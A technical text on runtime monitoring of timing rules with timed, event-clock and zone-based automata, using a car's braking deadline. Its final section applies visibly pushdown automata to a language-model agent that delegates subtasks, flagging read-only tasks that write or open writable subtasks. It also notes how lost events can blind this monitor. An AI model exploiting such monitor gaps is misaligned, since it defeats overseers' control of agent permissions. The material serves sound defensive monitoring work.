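| (*brake*, 4.35) | Violation, x = 0.35 | Free, x = 0.15 |

The extra reset hides the violation. The effect would be much worse with a real detector. A camera that takes ten frames a second can produce a *ped* every tenth of a second while the pedestrian is in view. Each *ped* would reset the clock, so x would never exceed 0.1, and the car could drive towards the pedestrian for five seconds before braking without triggering the transition for a late *brake*.

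One clock is enough even if the second *ped* refers to another person. A *brake* within 0.3 seconds of the first detection is also within 0.3 seconds of any detection in between, so the monitor only needs to track the time since the oldest unanswered detection. To enforce a minimum time between events, the monitor tracks the time since the newest event instead. Pinisetty and colleagues give the example of a server that must not receive two requests less than five time units apart. Their automaton resets its clock on every permitted request, because a request far enough from the previous one is also far enough from all earlier ones.

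The braking automaton permits some behaviour that its designer may not want. After (*ped*, 1.00)(*brake*, 1.10) it is back in Free, so it allows an *acc* at 1.15 even if the pedestrian is still in front of the car. Forbidding this requires another location, in which *acc* stays forbidden for some time after the brake command. The verdict also depends on when the controller sends *brake*. If it sends the command in every control cycle while it is braking, a new *ped* during the manoeuvre is soon followed by a *brake*. If it sends one command when braking starts and another only when braking ends, a new *ped* in between opens a deadline that the controller will miss even though it is braking correctly.

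### What a guard can compare

Some rules need more than one clock because their time limits overlap. Alur and Dill describe an automaton for events that repeat in the order a, b, c, d, where c must come less than one time unit after a, and d more than two after b. Event b occurs between a and c, so the clock started at a is still in use when the second measurement begins. The automaton therefore uses two clocks, resetting x on a and y on b. On the trace (a, 2)(b, 2.7)(c, 2.8)(d, 5), x is 0.8 when c arrives and y is 2.3 when d arrives, so both guards hold.

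The constants in guards can be any non-negative rational numbers. Pinisetty and colleagues allow only whole numbers, but a designer can get the same effect by measuring time in tenths of a second and writing x ≤ 3 instead of x ≤ 0.3. Alur and Dill also consider guards that compare two clocks, such as x ≤ y + 2, and find that these guards don't let timed automata express anything more.

If guards could add clock values, as in x + y ≤ x′ + y′, an automaton could require the delay between b and c to be exactly twice the preceding delay between a and b. Alur and Dill proved that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton with such guards accepts at least one trace. An ordinary timed automaton can compare a delay with a constant, but not with an earlier delay.

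A related limit is that a clock measures only time, so it cannot track the speed on which a braking deadline may depend. The designer can approximate such a deadline by replacing *ped* with two events, one for detections at low speed and one for those at high speed, each with its own pending location and constant. This works for a few speed ranges, but for more, it may be easier to use a hybrid automaton, whose variables can follow physical quantities as well as time. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* uses a hybrid automaton for an adaptive cruise control whose main controller is assumed to be faulty. It computes a curve relating speed to distance and uses the curve to restrict the permitted commands, which range from accelerating to stopping, across five control modes.

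### Testing for determinism

The door automaton had exactly one entry in each cell of its table. In a timed automaton, a cell may contain several transitions as long as their guards divide up the possible clock values. Alur and Dill call an automaton deterministic if it has a single initial location and the guards g₁ and g₂ of any two transitions from the same location on the same event are never both true (g₁ ∧ g₂ is unsatisfiable).

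With one clock, checking determinism means checking that intervals do not overlap, and most mistakes happen at their endpoints. Suppose someone writes the two *brake* transitions from Pending by hand, with x ≤ 0.3 leading to Free and x ≥ 0.3 leading to Violation. Both guards hold at x = 0.3, so the trace (*ped*, 1.00)(*brake*, 1.30) has one run that ends in Free and another that ends in Violation. Changing the guards to x < 0.3 and x > 0.3 removes the overlap but leaves no transition for x = 0.3. When time stamps have only two decimal places, x will regularly be exactly 0.3.

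Violation guards derived by negation pass the test automatically, since ¬(g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₖ) cannot be true at the same time as any of g₁, …, gₖ. The designer only has to compare the permitted transitions with each other, and the braking automaton doesn't need even this check because each location has at most one permitted transition per event. The derived guards also cover every case that the permitted guards don't. Each event at each time therefore allows exactly one transition, and every timed trace has exactly one run.

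### Why complementing needs determinism

If an automaton for permitted traces has exactly one run per trace, an engineer can turn it into an automaton for violations by swapping its accepting and rejecting locations and leaving the transitions unchanged. The run on each trace ends in one kind of location or the other, so the new automaton accepts exactly the traces that the old one rejected, which form the complement of the original set.

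Engineers also need complements to check a model of a system against a rule. The model satisfies the rule if none of its traces belongs to the rule's complement. Alur and Dill showed that this check is PSPACE-complete when the rule's automaton is deterministic, so an algorithm can always complete it but may take exponential time. The check is undecidable for nondeterministic automata.

Swapping fails for nondeterministic automata because one trace can have several runs. Alur and Dill illustrate the problem with a single event, a, and the set of traces in which some two a's occur exactly one time unit apart. As a rule for a controller, this might be "never issue two of these commands exactly one second apart", with the set containing the violations. A nondeterministic automaton recognises it with one clock and three locations:

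- In Start, every a leads back to Start. The automaton may instead move to Wait on an a and reset x.
- In Wait, every a leads back to Wait. If x = 1, the automaton may instead move to Found.
- In Found, the only accepting location, every a leads back to Found.

A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its runs ends in an accepting location. On the trace (a, 0.5)(a, 1.5), the run that leaves Start on the first a reaches Found, so the automaton accepts. Another run stays in Start. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting locations makes Start accepting, so the new automaton accepts this trace too. It accepts every trace, because a run can always stay in Start.

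Alur and Dill show that no timed automaton of either kind recognises the complement, so no other construction would work. Such an automaton would have to check that no two a's are one unit apart, and there is no limit to how many a's can occur within one unit.

### A rule that no deterministic timed automaton can check

Therefore no deterministic timed automaton recognises the original set either, since swapping its accepting and non-accepting locations would give an automaton for the complement. *Event-clock automata* (Alur, Fix and Henzinger, 1999) contains an argument about a similar set of traces, which shows directly why a deterministic automaton fails here.

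Suppose a deterministic automaton with m clocks could detect two a's exactly one second apart, and all the constants in its guards are multiples of 1/k seconds. Let m + 1 events a occur at different times strictly between 0 and 1/k seconds. A clock holds the time since its last reset, so m clocks can record the times of at most m of these events. At least one event therefore occurs at a time s that no clock records.

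The next a is a violation if it comes at exactly s + 1, but not if it comes slightly later, at a time that is not one second after any earlier event. At time s + 1, every clock differs from one second by more than zero but less than 1/k. Its value therefore lies strictly between two neighbouring multiples of 1/k, and a small enough delay does not move it past either of them. Every guard gives the same result in both cases, so the automaton must give both traces the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

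The rule is still a safety property, and a program could monitor it by keeping a list of all time stamps from the last second. But that list has no maximum length, whereas a timed automaton has a fixed number of clocks.

Real controllers often enforce a minimum time between commands, which the theory does not assume. If commands are always at least a tenth of a second apart, a command issued exactly one second ago is at most ten commands back. A deterministic automaton then needs at most ten clocks, which it resets in rotation.

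The difficulty also disappears if the rule allows some tolerance. For example, a rule might forbid two commands between 0.9 and 1 second apart. When three commands fall within a tenth of a second, the monitor can discard the middle one, because any later command that comes 0.9 to 1 second after it also comes 0.9 to 1 second after the first or the last. The monitor therefore never needs more than about twenty clocks, however fast the commands arrive. Few engineers would write a rule about an exact instant, so deadlines in practice are less likely to run into this limit than one might expect from the theory.

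Finkel (2007) proved in *Undecidable problems about timed automata* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary timed automaton has a deterministic equivalent, or whether any timed automaton recognises the complement of its language. Finding the smallest number of clocks needed to recognise the same language is also undecidable. A tool that translates temporal logic rules into timed automata therefore cannot rely on a general procedure to make the results deterministic afterwards. Designers can write the automaton deterministically from the start, as with the braking rule, or use a class of automata that can always be determinised.

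### Event-clock automata

Alur and colleagues obtain such a class by removing the automaton's control over clock resets. An event-clock automaton has two clocks for each event a. The recording clock xₐ holds the time since the last a, and the predicting clock yₐ holds the time until the next one. Either clock is undefined if there is no such event. Transitions have guards but no resets, so every clock's value depends only on the trace, not on which transitions the automaton took.

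An event-clock automaton can be determinised because all its runs over the same trace share the same clock values. A program that follows all the runs only has to track the set of locations they have reached, as it would for a finite automaton. In an ordinary nondeterministic timed automaton, two runs over the same trace may have reset the same clock at different moments, so the program must store separate clock values for each run. In the example with Start, Wait and Found, every new a can add another value to store.

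The deterministic automaton has one location for each such set. Suppose that from the current set, an event allows a transition to p with guard g and a transition to q with guard h. The deterministic automaton replaces them with

- a transition to the set {p, q} with guard g ∧ h;
- a transition to {p} with guard g ∧ ¬h;
- a transition to {q} with guard ¬g ∧ h.

If neither g nor h holds, all runs end, which is a violation if the automaton describes permitted traces. The three guards are mutually exclusive, so the resulting automaton passes the determinism test. An automaton with n locations may grow to about 2ⁿ locations, but the number of clocks and the constants in the guards stay the same.

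Many common timing rules fit into this class. One example in the paper requires every request to get a response within three seconds and successive requests to be at least five seconds apart. The recording clock for requests is enough to check both conditions. It works for the deadline because a second request during the three seconds would break the spacing requirement, so the last request is always the one waiting for a response.

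Pedestrian detections have no such minimum distance. The recording clock for *ped* restarts on every detection, which is the faulty reset from the second trace. The automaton can use its locations to record something about the first delay, but only which guards held. If the guards use constants in tenths of a second, the automaton cannot distinguish (*ped*, 1.00)(*ped*, 1.15)(*brake*, 1.29) from (*ped*, 1.00)(*ped*, 1.15)(*brake*, 1.31), although only the second trace breaks the rule. The recording clock reads 0.15 at the second *ped* in both traces, then 0.14 at *brake* in the first and 0.16 in the second, and all of these values lie between 0.1 and 0.2. Finer constants would separate this pair, but the automaton would still be unable to distinguish some other pair of traces that are closer together.

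Alur and colleagues prove a similar result for traces of three a's in which the first and third are exactly one time unit apart. A deterministic timed automaton with one clock recognises these traces, but no event-clock automaton can, even with predicting clocks. Event-clock automata therefore cannot express some rules that a designer could write by hand as deterministic timed automata.

A predicting clock handles the braking rule. At the *ped* that leaves Free, the automaton checks that the next *brake* is at most 0.3 seconds away. In the second trace, the clock reads 0.35 at time 4.00, so the automaton can reject at once. This is useful for checking a recorded drive, but a monitor on a moving car does not have that value at 4.00 because the *brake* has not happened yet.

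A live monitor can use another extension that the paper proposes, a clock that records the time since a formula about the order of events was last true. For the braking rule, the formula would be "this event is a *ped*, and no other *ped* has occurred since the last *brake*". The trace alone still determines when this clock restarts, so determinisation still works. In Pending, the clock has the same value as x.

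## Checking a timed property during operation

A program can run the braking automaton beside the car with the following loop, which works for any deterministic timed automaton:

```
location ← initial location
last ← 0
set every clock to 0
repeat:
    wait for the next event e with time stamp t
    add t − last to every clock
    last ← t
    find the transition from location on e whose guard holds
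    set the clocks that this transition resets to 0
    location ← the target of this transition
    if location is ⊥: report "violated" and stop
    otherwise: report "undecided"
```

The search always finds exactly one transition, because the automaton is deterministic and complete. With c clocks and k transitions to choose from, one pass takes c additions, at most k guard checks and at most c resets. For the braking automaton that means one addition and at most two comparisons, however long the car has been driving.

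The program can also store the time of each clock's last reset and subtract when a guard needs the value. Either way, it should hold times as whole numbers, for example in milliseconds. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 1.30 − 1.00 gives 0.30000000000000004, which is greater than 0.3. A monitor that computes in seconds would therefore report the trace (*ped*, 1.00)(*brake*, 1.30) as a violation, although the car met the 0.3-second limit.

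### When the deadline passes and nothing happens

The loop does nothing until an event arrives. On the trace (*ped*, 4.00)(*ped*, 4.20)(*brake*, 4.35), it reports the missed 4.30 deadline only at 4.35. If the car never braked and no other event came, the loop would never report the violation.

To solve this, the program sets a timer to t + (0.3 − x), the time at which x reaches 0.3, whenever the automaton enters or stays in Pending. At the first *ped* this gives 4.00 + 0.30 = 4.30. At the second, x is already 0.20, so the result is again 4.30. The program cancels the timer when the automaton leaves Pending. A *brake* at exactly 4.30 still meets the deadline, so the verdict is due just after 4.30.

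Events also take time to reach the monitor. If the controller brakes at 4.29 and the message arrives at 4.31, a timer that raises the alarm just after 4.30 reports a violation that did not happen. When delivery can take up to 0.05 seconds, the monitor must wait until just after 4.35 before it can rule out a timely *brake*.

The monitoring algorithm in *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) takes the timer's signals as input along with events. Each input is either an event with its time stamp or a time point alone, which means only that time has advanced that far. In one example, every a must be followed by a b within 30 time units. If an a occurs at time 20 and no b follows, the verdict is undecided at every time point up to 50 and violated at any later one. Another program still has to send the time points, and the monitor cannot raise an alarm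 until the next one arrives.

### Counting in ticks

Discrete timed automata measure time in whole ticks, so they suit devices whose software runs in fixed cycles, as in work on enforcers for pacemakers. However, rounding event times to ticks can change a verdict.

Suppose a tick lasts 0.1 seconds and the monitor rounds every time stamp down. A *ped* at 4.00 seconds falls in tick 40, and a *brake* at 4.39 seconds falls in tick 43. A monitor that allows three ticks between them accepts the brake, although it came 0.09 seconds after the 0.3-second deadline.

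In general, if two events are n ticks apart, the time between them is more than n − 1 and less than n + 1 ticks. A bound of two ticks is therefore safe, since it guarantees a gap below 0.3 seconds, but it rejects some timely responses. With *ped* at 4.09 and *brake* at 4.30, the events are again three ticks apart, so the monitor rejects the response even though the car braked after 0.21 seconds. It accepts a gap of 0.25 seconds if *ped* comes in the first half of a tick and rejects it otherwise.

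A monitor can avoid both mistakes by admitting that three ticks are ambiguous.

| Ticks between *ped* and *brake* | True gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | below 0.3 s | on time |
| 3 | between 0.2 and 0.4 s | unclear |
| 4 or more | above 0.3 s | late |

Shorter ticks shrink the ambiguous range. With one-millisecond ticks, only a count of exactly 300 is ambiguous, because the true gap could then be anywhere between 0.299 and 0.301 seconds.

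Ticks also remove the need for a separate timer, because each tick is an input to the automaton. After a *ped* in tick 40, a monitor with the two-tick bound raises the alarm when tick 43 begins, at 4.30. The actual deadline is between 4.30 and 4.40, depending on when the detection came during tick 40, so the alarm is never late but may be up to a tenth of a second early.

### Errors in the time stamps

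Even fine ticks do not help if the time stamps are wrong. Suppose each stamp may be off by up to 0.05 seconds in either direction, and the monitor receives (*ped*, 4.00)(*brake*, 4.27). The measured gap is 0.27 seconds, but the true gap could be anywhere from 0.17 seconds, if the first stamp is too early and the second too late, to 0.37 seconds, if the errors are reversed. Only part of that range meets the 0.3-second deadline, so the correct verdict is "undecided". The monitor can confirm a timely brake only when the measured gap is at most 0.2 seconds, and a late one only when it exceeds 0.4 seconds.

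No later event will show whether this *brake* was on time, unlike the earlier "undecided" cases, which later events could still settle. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the car should do. Treating the case as a violation causes false alarms when the brake was on time, while carrying on means accepting some late brakes.

The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. If the clock that produces the stamps is always 0.05 seconds behind, both stamps shift by the same amount and the gap between them is exact. It is worth finding out which case applies before changing a deadline.

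### Zones

After the uncertain *brake*, the automaton may be in Free or in ⊥, with infinitely many possible clock values, which the monitor can describe using zones. A zone is a set of clock values defined by constraints of the form x ≤ c or x − y ≤ c, where ≤ may also be <, =, ≥ or >. The monitor stores a list of pairs, each consisting of a location and a zone.

Grosen and colleagues add a clock G that no transition resets, so it always holds the time since the start. When an event arrives with an interval instead of an exact time stamp, the monitor processes each stored pair in four steps:

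1. Let time pass, by removing the upper limits on all clocks while keeping the differences between them.
2. Restrict G to the event's interval.
3. For each transition on this event, keep only the clock values that satisfy its guard, and drop the transition if none do.
4. Set the clocks that the transition resets to zero.

In the example, *ped* occurs between 3.95 and 4.05, so the automaton enters Pending with x = 0 and G in that range. Both clocks advance at the same rate, so G − x stays between 3.95 and 4.05. When *brake* occurs, G is between 4.22 and 4.32, so x is between 4.22 − 4.05 = 0.17 and 4.32 − 3.95 = 0.37, the same range as before. Values of x up to 0.3 satisfy the guard on the transition to Free, and larger values satisfy the guard on the transition to ⊥. Since both locations are possible, the monitor reports "undecided".

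A program can store a zone as a small table, called a difference bound matrix, in which each entry is an upper limit on the row's clock minus the column's clock. An additional "clock" that is always zero covers limits on single clocks. Just before the guards split it, the zone in the example is

| | 0 | x | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | −0.17 | −4.22 |
| **x** | 0.37 | 0 | −3.95 |
| **G** | 4.32 | 4.05 | 0 |

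The entry −0.17, for instance, means 0 − x ≤ −0.17, which is the same as x ≥ 0.17. For n clocks the table has (n + 1)² entries, and letting time pass, applying a guard and resetting a clock are simple operations on it. An older method instead divides the clock values into many small fixed regions. Grosen and colleagues note that zones are faster by an order of magnitude in many cases.

The same list of pairs handles nondeterministic automata. When an event permits several transitions, the monitor follows all of them and stores every result. If the time stamps are exact, each zone contains just one value for each clock, but the list can have many entries. If the automaton is also deterministic, the list always has one entry, and the method reduces to the loop at the start of this section.

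To give all three verdicts, the algorithm needs one automaton for the rule and another for its complement. Not every timed automaton has a complement, as the rule about two commands exactly one second apart showed. Grosen and colleagues expect users to write rules in metric interval temporal logic, which avoids the problem. The core of the braking rule, for example, is "always, if *ped*, then *brake* within 0.3 seconds". The logic does not allow a time limit to be a single instant, so it cannot express "exactly one second later". Every formula in the logic has an equivalent automaton, and so does its negation.

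### Reporting a violation before the deadline

A monitor is anticipatory if it reports a violation as soon as no good continuation remains, even if the automaton has not yet entered ⊥.

Suppose the car must also switch on its hazard lights after braking for a pedestrian, at least 0.2 seconds after *brake* and at most 0.4 seconds after *ped*. Clock x measures the time since *ped*, and clock y the time since *brake*. If the car brakes 0.25 seconds after *ped*, it meets the braking deadline, but the earliest it is allowed to switch on the lights is 0.45 seconds after *ped*, which is too late. The violation is therefore certain as soon as the car brakes, 0.15 seconds before the hazard-light deadline passes.

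This example also shows why zones must include constraints on differences between clocks. Once the car has braked, the lights can still come on at a permitted time only if x ≤ 0.4 and x − y ≤ 0.2. Since x and y grow at the same rate, x − y stays at its value at the moment of braking, which is 0.25 here.

The algorithm finds such conditions before operation begins. It uses a timed Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if some run on it visits an accepting location infinitely often. For the braking rule, Free is accepting and Pending is not, so a run that stays in Pending forever does not count as correct. The algorithm searches backwards from the accepting locations and collects the states from which a run can keep returning to them. For the braking rule, these are

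- Free, with any value of x;
- Pending, with x ≤ 0.3.

After each input, the monitor checks whether any stored state is still in this collection. If none is, it reports "violated". For example, a time point of 4.31 after a *ped* at 4.00 gives x = 0.31 in Pending, which is outside the collection, so the monitor detects the missed deadline without a separate rule. The monitor runs the same check on the automaton for the complement and reports "satisfied for good" when none of that automaton's stored states can continue to an accepting run.

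One technical obstacle is that the mathematics allows infinitely many events in a finite time, for example at times 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on. The rule "some event occurs at least 20 time units after the first" always holds in reality if events keep coming and time keeps passing, but this impossible sequence violates it. Grosen and colleagues exclude such sequences by combining each automaton with a small one that accepts a trace only if time grows without bound. With this addition, their tool, MoniTAal, reported "satisfied" before the first event, rather than only after an event at time 20.

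### What the zone monitor costs

Grosen and colleagues tested MoniTAal on a simulated gear controller, based on a model that researchers developed with an automotive software company. The controller was programmed rather than learned. The rule they checked limits the time between a request and the change of gear. For changes to or from neutral, for example, the gear must change between 150 and 900 time units after the request. Different limits apply when the engine reports certain errors.

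In a test of fault detection, the simulated controller could change gear up to 150 time units too early or too late, and the monitor received each event's time only as an interval of 100 time units. It reported a violation in all 1,000 runs. The longest run had 65 gear changes before the monitor reported a violation, because a response just outside the limits can still be consistent with them when the timestamps are this coarse.

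The speed tests used traces of up to 10,000 events. The last column of the table below gives the total number of states stored for the rule's automaton and its complement.

| Time stamps | Impossible sequences excluded | Total for 10,000 events | Longest response | Most states stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | no | 40 ms | 21 µs | 2 |
| Exact | yes | 98 ms | 30 µs | 2 |
| Intervals | no | 68 ms | 23 µs | 3 |
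| Intervals | yes | 421 ms | 88 µs | 13 |

The slowest of these responses takes less than a thousandth of the 0.3 seconds in the braking rule. But the automata were small, and larger ones can produce many more states.

An extended version of the paper compares MoniTAal with two monitoring tools, MonPoly and Reelay. MightyPPL, a translator published in 2026, turned the formulas into automata for MoniTAal. The tools checked ten safety properties, each with three sets of time limits, on logs of about a million events. Reelay was fastest every time, at 0.3 to 0.9 seconds per log. MoniTAal took 1.1 to 4.9 seconds, including the translation, and MonPoly took 1.4 to 6.5. Reelay used the most memory, between 45 and 80 megabytes, compared with at most 22 for MoniTAal and about 4 or 5 for MonPoly.

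Despite these figures, Reelay isn't the best choice for every rule. It accepts only formulas about the past, and MonPoly treats time as discrete. Both evaluate finite traces, whereas MoniTAal's verdicts account for all infinite continuations. The figures suggest that any of the three would be fast enough to check a simple deadline on a car.

### Unknown delay between system and monitor

A message from the controller to the monitor may take a few milliseconds, and the exact delay is often unknown. In *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay*, Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues (2024) divide this delay into an unknown latency that is the same for every event and a jitter that varies from event to event up to a known limit.

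In one example, the rule is that a must occur within the first 10 milliseconds and b must not occur within the first 20. The monitor receives a at 17.3 milliseconds and b at 27.1. For the rule to hold, a must have been delayed by at least 7.3 milliseconds and b by less than 7.1, so the two delays would differ by more than 0.2 milliseconds. If the jitter is at most 0.2 milliseconds, this is impossible, so the system has broken the rule whatever the latency is.

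With a jitter of up to 0.3 milliseconds, the rule may have held, but only if the latency is at least 7 and less than 7.1 milliseconds. The algorithm reports "undecided" along with this range. An engineer who later measures the latency as 6 milliseconds can then conclude that the system broke the rule. The range is especially useful because later events cannot settle some undecided verdicts. For example, suppose event a must occur within 10 milliseconds, there is no jitter, the latency is anywhere from 0 to 10 milliseconds, and a arrives at 15 milliseconds. The rule held if the latency is at least 5 milliseconds and failed otherwise.

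Separating latency from jitter helps with the braking rule because the rule concerns the time between two events, so the latency cancels out. If the monitor measures a gap of 0.27 seconds and the jitter is at most 0.02, the true gap is between 0.25 and 0.29 seconds, so the car braked on time. A latency of a full second would not change this result, though the alarm for a missed deadline would come a second late.

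Fränzle and colleagues implement the method by adding two clocks to the automaton, one for when an event occurs and one for when it should reach the monitor. The difference between these clocks is the latency, so a zone can record its possible values, and each new event may rule some of them out.

They tested the method on six response deadlines for the simulated gear controller, with a latency of up to 100 time units and a jitter of up to 5. The controller met all six, so the monitor never reached a final verdict and had to keep running. It took 3.9 seconds to process 10,000 events, compared with 0.38 seconds when it didn't have to account for delay. The longest response was just under 1.2 milliseconds.

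The growth in memory is more worrying than the speed. The monitor never stored more than 12 states without delay, but with delay it stored up to 39 over the first 1,000 events and up to 266 over 10,000, growing roughly in proportion to the trace's length. At ten events a second, 10,000 events cover about 17 minutes of driving. If the growth continued, a monitor that runs all day would need a way to merge or discard old states. The method also assumes that events arrive in the order they occurred and that the clocks of the system and the monitor do not drift apart.

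### Using assumptions about the system

A monitor that works from inputs and outputs alone must allow for every continuation, including ones that the physical system cannot produce. Knowledge about the system can rule these out. Suppose the brakes take at least 0.1 seconds to grip after a command, and the deadline of 0.3 seconds applies to the grip. If the controller has issued no command by 0.2 seconds after *ped*, the brakes can no longer grip in time, so the monitor can raise the alarm just after 4.20 instead of 4.30.

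In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) express assumptions about the system as a timed automaton and combine it with the automaton for the property. Their monitor then checks only continuations that both automata permit. An observation can record that an event occurred at some point in an interval, or that certain events may have occurred any number of times without reaching the monitor.

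The assumption may be wrong, so they add a fourth verdict, "out of model", for when the observations fit no behaviour that the assumption allows. They prove that a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" never changes to its opposite, but it can later change to "out of model", and by then the car may already have acted on it. Assumptions about how long the brakes take to grip have some basis in physics, but an assumption that a neural network always responds within a certain time usually rests on past runs and may fail on an unfamiliar input.

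Cimatti and colleagues tested the method on three artificial systems, none of which was learned. One system produces ten events in a fixed order, each 50 to 100 time units after the previous one, and the last must come within 675 units of the first. If the eighth event comes 600 units after the first, the remaining two steps take at least 100 more, so the system will miss the deadline. If the eighth event comes at 470 units, the remaining steps take at most 200, so the system will meet it. The monitor reached a final verdict before the last event in 522 of 1,000 random sequences. Without the assumption about the system's behavior, it did so in 33.

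Another test shows that a monitor can detect an event it never observes. A conveyor belt normally takes 8 to 10 time units per task, but after a hidden, permanent fault it takes 7 to 9. A task of 7.5 units proves that the fault has occurred, while one of 8.5 units is consistent with either case. The monitor received the time of each start, stop and movement only as an interval of 2 time units, so it usually had to combine evidence from several tasks. Suppose the belt starts at exactly 1 and stops between 8 and 10. Without a fault, it must have stopped at 9 or later, so the next start must be at 11 or later and the next stop at 19 or later. If the monitor observes that stop between 16 and 18, the belt must be faulty, although the first task alone was inconclusive. Over 1,000 simulated runs with a faulty belt, the monitor found the fault after two observations in 93 runs, and the slowest detection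 took 77 observations.

Unobservable events make the monitor slower because it must consider all the times when they could have occurred. In a sequence of 100 events with two stretches of 20 unobservable events, the longest response time was 116 microseconds. With 5,000 unobservable events in a row, it was 32 milliseconds. The stored set shrinks again when an observable event arrives.

Large assumptions require far more computation. In the third system, several jobs compete for two resources, and the assumption automaton records the status of every job.

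| Jobs | Locations in the assumption | Longest response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.1 ms |
| 5 | 352 | 2.8 ms |
| 8 | 5,888 | 199 ms |
| 9 | 14,336 | 1,295 ms |

With nine jobs, computing one verdict takes more than four times as long as the braking deadline. Using assumptions to gain a tenth of a second therefore requires a small automaton, for example one that models only the brakes.

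## Writing rules about nested tasks as visibly pushdown automata

Clocks let a monitor check deadlines, but they don't keep track of nested tasks. Suppose a language-model agent can delegate part of its job to a subtask, which can delegate in turn, and each task has permission either to write files or only to read them. When a subtask ends, the task that opened it resumes with the permission it had before. A monitor therefore has to store the permission of every open task, and there is no fixed limit on how many tasks can be open at once.

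A stack is the natural place to store them, because it is a list that changes only at one end. A push adds a symbol on top, and a pop removes the top symbol. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack. In a visibly pushdown automaton, the event alone decides whether the automaton pushes, pops or leaves the stack unchanged. In *Visibly Pushdown Languages* (2005), Alur and Madhusudan developed these automata to check programs whose procedures call one another. According to *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata*, Mehlhorn had introduced the model earlier as "input-driven pushdown automata", and Alur and Madhusudan reintroduced it in 2004.

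### Calls, returns and internal events

The designer first divides the alphabet Σ into three sets that do not overlap:

- calls (Σ_call), on which the automaton pushes one symbol;
- returns (Σ_ret), on which it pops one symbol;
- internal events (Σ_int), which leave the stack unchanged.

A deterministic visibly pushdown automaton for a safety property then consists of

- a finite set L of locations, including an initial location ℓ₀ and a violation location ⊥;
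- a finite stack alphabet Γ, including a bottom marker #;
- a function δ_call from L × Σ_call to L × (Γ without #), which gives the next location and the symbol to push;
- a function δ_ret from L × Σ_ret × Γ to L, which gives the next location and may depend on the top symbol;
- a function δ_int from L × Σ_int to L, which gives the next location.

Alur and Madhusudan write the bottom marker as ⊥, which would clash with the symbol for the violation location. In *Model Checking Temporal Properties of Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, Winkler, Gehnen and Katoen (2021) require all three functions to be total, so each has a value for every combination of arguments. This is the door automaton's rule of one entry per cell, and it again gives every trace exactly one run. To make ⊥ absorbing, the designer makes all three functions lead from ⊥ back to ⊥. A call from ⊥ still pushes a symbol, but the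 choice of symbol no longer matters.

The state of a running automaton is its location and the contents of its stack. The run starts in ℓ₀ with only # on the stack. If a return arrives when # is on top, the automaton reads # but leaves it in place, so the designer can specify how to handle a return when no call is open.

In this definition, only returns can depend on the stack, so the effect of an internal event cannot depend on the caller's permission, for example. Alur and Madhusudan point out that this restriction does not make the automata less expressive, because an automaton can keep a copy of the top symbol in its location. Each push then stores the new symbol together with the one below it, so that the automaton can restore the correct copy after a pop.

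### The delegation rule in full

The agent opens a subtask with *open_w* if the subtask may write and with *open_r* if it is read-only. It ends the current subtask with *close*. The top level may write. A read-only task may not write or open a subtask that may write, since it could otherwise get around its restriction by delegating.

The two kinds of *open* are calls, *close* is a return, and *write* is an internal event. The automaton's two working locations, W and R, record the current task's permission. The stack holds the permissions of the tasks waiting for that task to finish, so Γ = {W, R, #}. Every *open* pushes the caller's permission, and the matching *close* restores it.

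| Location | *open_w* | *open_r* | *write* | *close*, W on top | *close*, R on top | *close*, # on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | W, push W | R, push W | W | W | R | ⊥ |
| R | ⊥ | R, push R | ⊥ | W | R | ⊥ |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

Apart from the last row, the table contains three kinds of violation transition: *write* in R, *open_w* in R, and *close* with nothing left to close. Two of the entries for *close* are never used and are there only to make the function total. The automaton cannot be in W with R on top of the stack, because a read-only task cannot have opened a writing one. It cannot be in R with # on top either, because the top level may write, so a read-only task always has a caller.

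The next table runs the automaton on two traces, with the top of the stack on the left.

| Step | First trace | State | Second trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | W, stack # | | W, stack # |
| 1 | *open_r* | R, stack W# | *open_r* | R, stack W# |
| 2 | *close* | W, stack # | *open_r* | R, stack RW# |
| 3 | *write* | W, stack # | *close* | R, stack W# |
| 4 | | | *write* | ⊥ |

In both traces the *write* comes directly after a *close*. In the first, the top level has resumed and may write, so the verdict is undecided. In the second, the outer read-only task has resumed, so its *write* is a violation. A monitor that had no stack and moved to W on every *close* would miss this violation.

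The stack also makes the monitor more sensitive to lost events. The door automaton returns to the right location at the next door event, but here one missing event leaves the stack off by one symbol from then on. If the *close* in the first trace never reaches the monitor, the automaton stays in R and raises a false alarm at the *write*. If an *open_r* is lost, the automaton allows writes by the read-only task. The trace then has one *close* too many, so the automaton raises an alarm if all the tasks end, though possibly long after the damage.

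### When a finite automaton is enough

No finite automaton can check the delegation rule if tasks may nest to any depth. The proof resembles the earlier one about *begin* and *end* events, but it does not need a trace that ends more subtasks than it has begun. A monitor for the rule therefore needs a stack even if the agent's software prevents such traces.

An automaton with n locations must reach the same location after i *open_r* events as after j, for some i < j. If i *close* events and one *write* follow, the *write* happens at the top level in the first trace, which the rule permits. In the second, j − i read-only tasks are still open, so the *write* breaks the rule. The automaton reaches the same location in both cases, so it gives both traces the same verdict.

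The proof needs arbitrarily deep nesting, and the software that runs an agent may well limit the depth. Suppose it allows at most eight open subtasks. A read-only task never opens a writing one, so the open subtasks always consist of some number i of writing tasks, with some number j of read-only tasks inside them. A finite automaton can use the pairs (i, j) as its locations:

- *open_w* leads from (i, 0) to (i + 1, 0), and is a violation if j > 0;
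- *open_r* leads from (i, j) to (i, j + 1);
- *close* lowers j by one, or i if j is already zero, and is a violation in (0, 0);
- *write* leaves (i, 0) unchanged, and is a violation if j > 0.

An attempt to open a ninth subtask is also a violation. At depth d there are d + 1 pairs, since j ranges from 0 to d. For depths 0 to 8 this gives 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 non-violating locations, plus ⊥.

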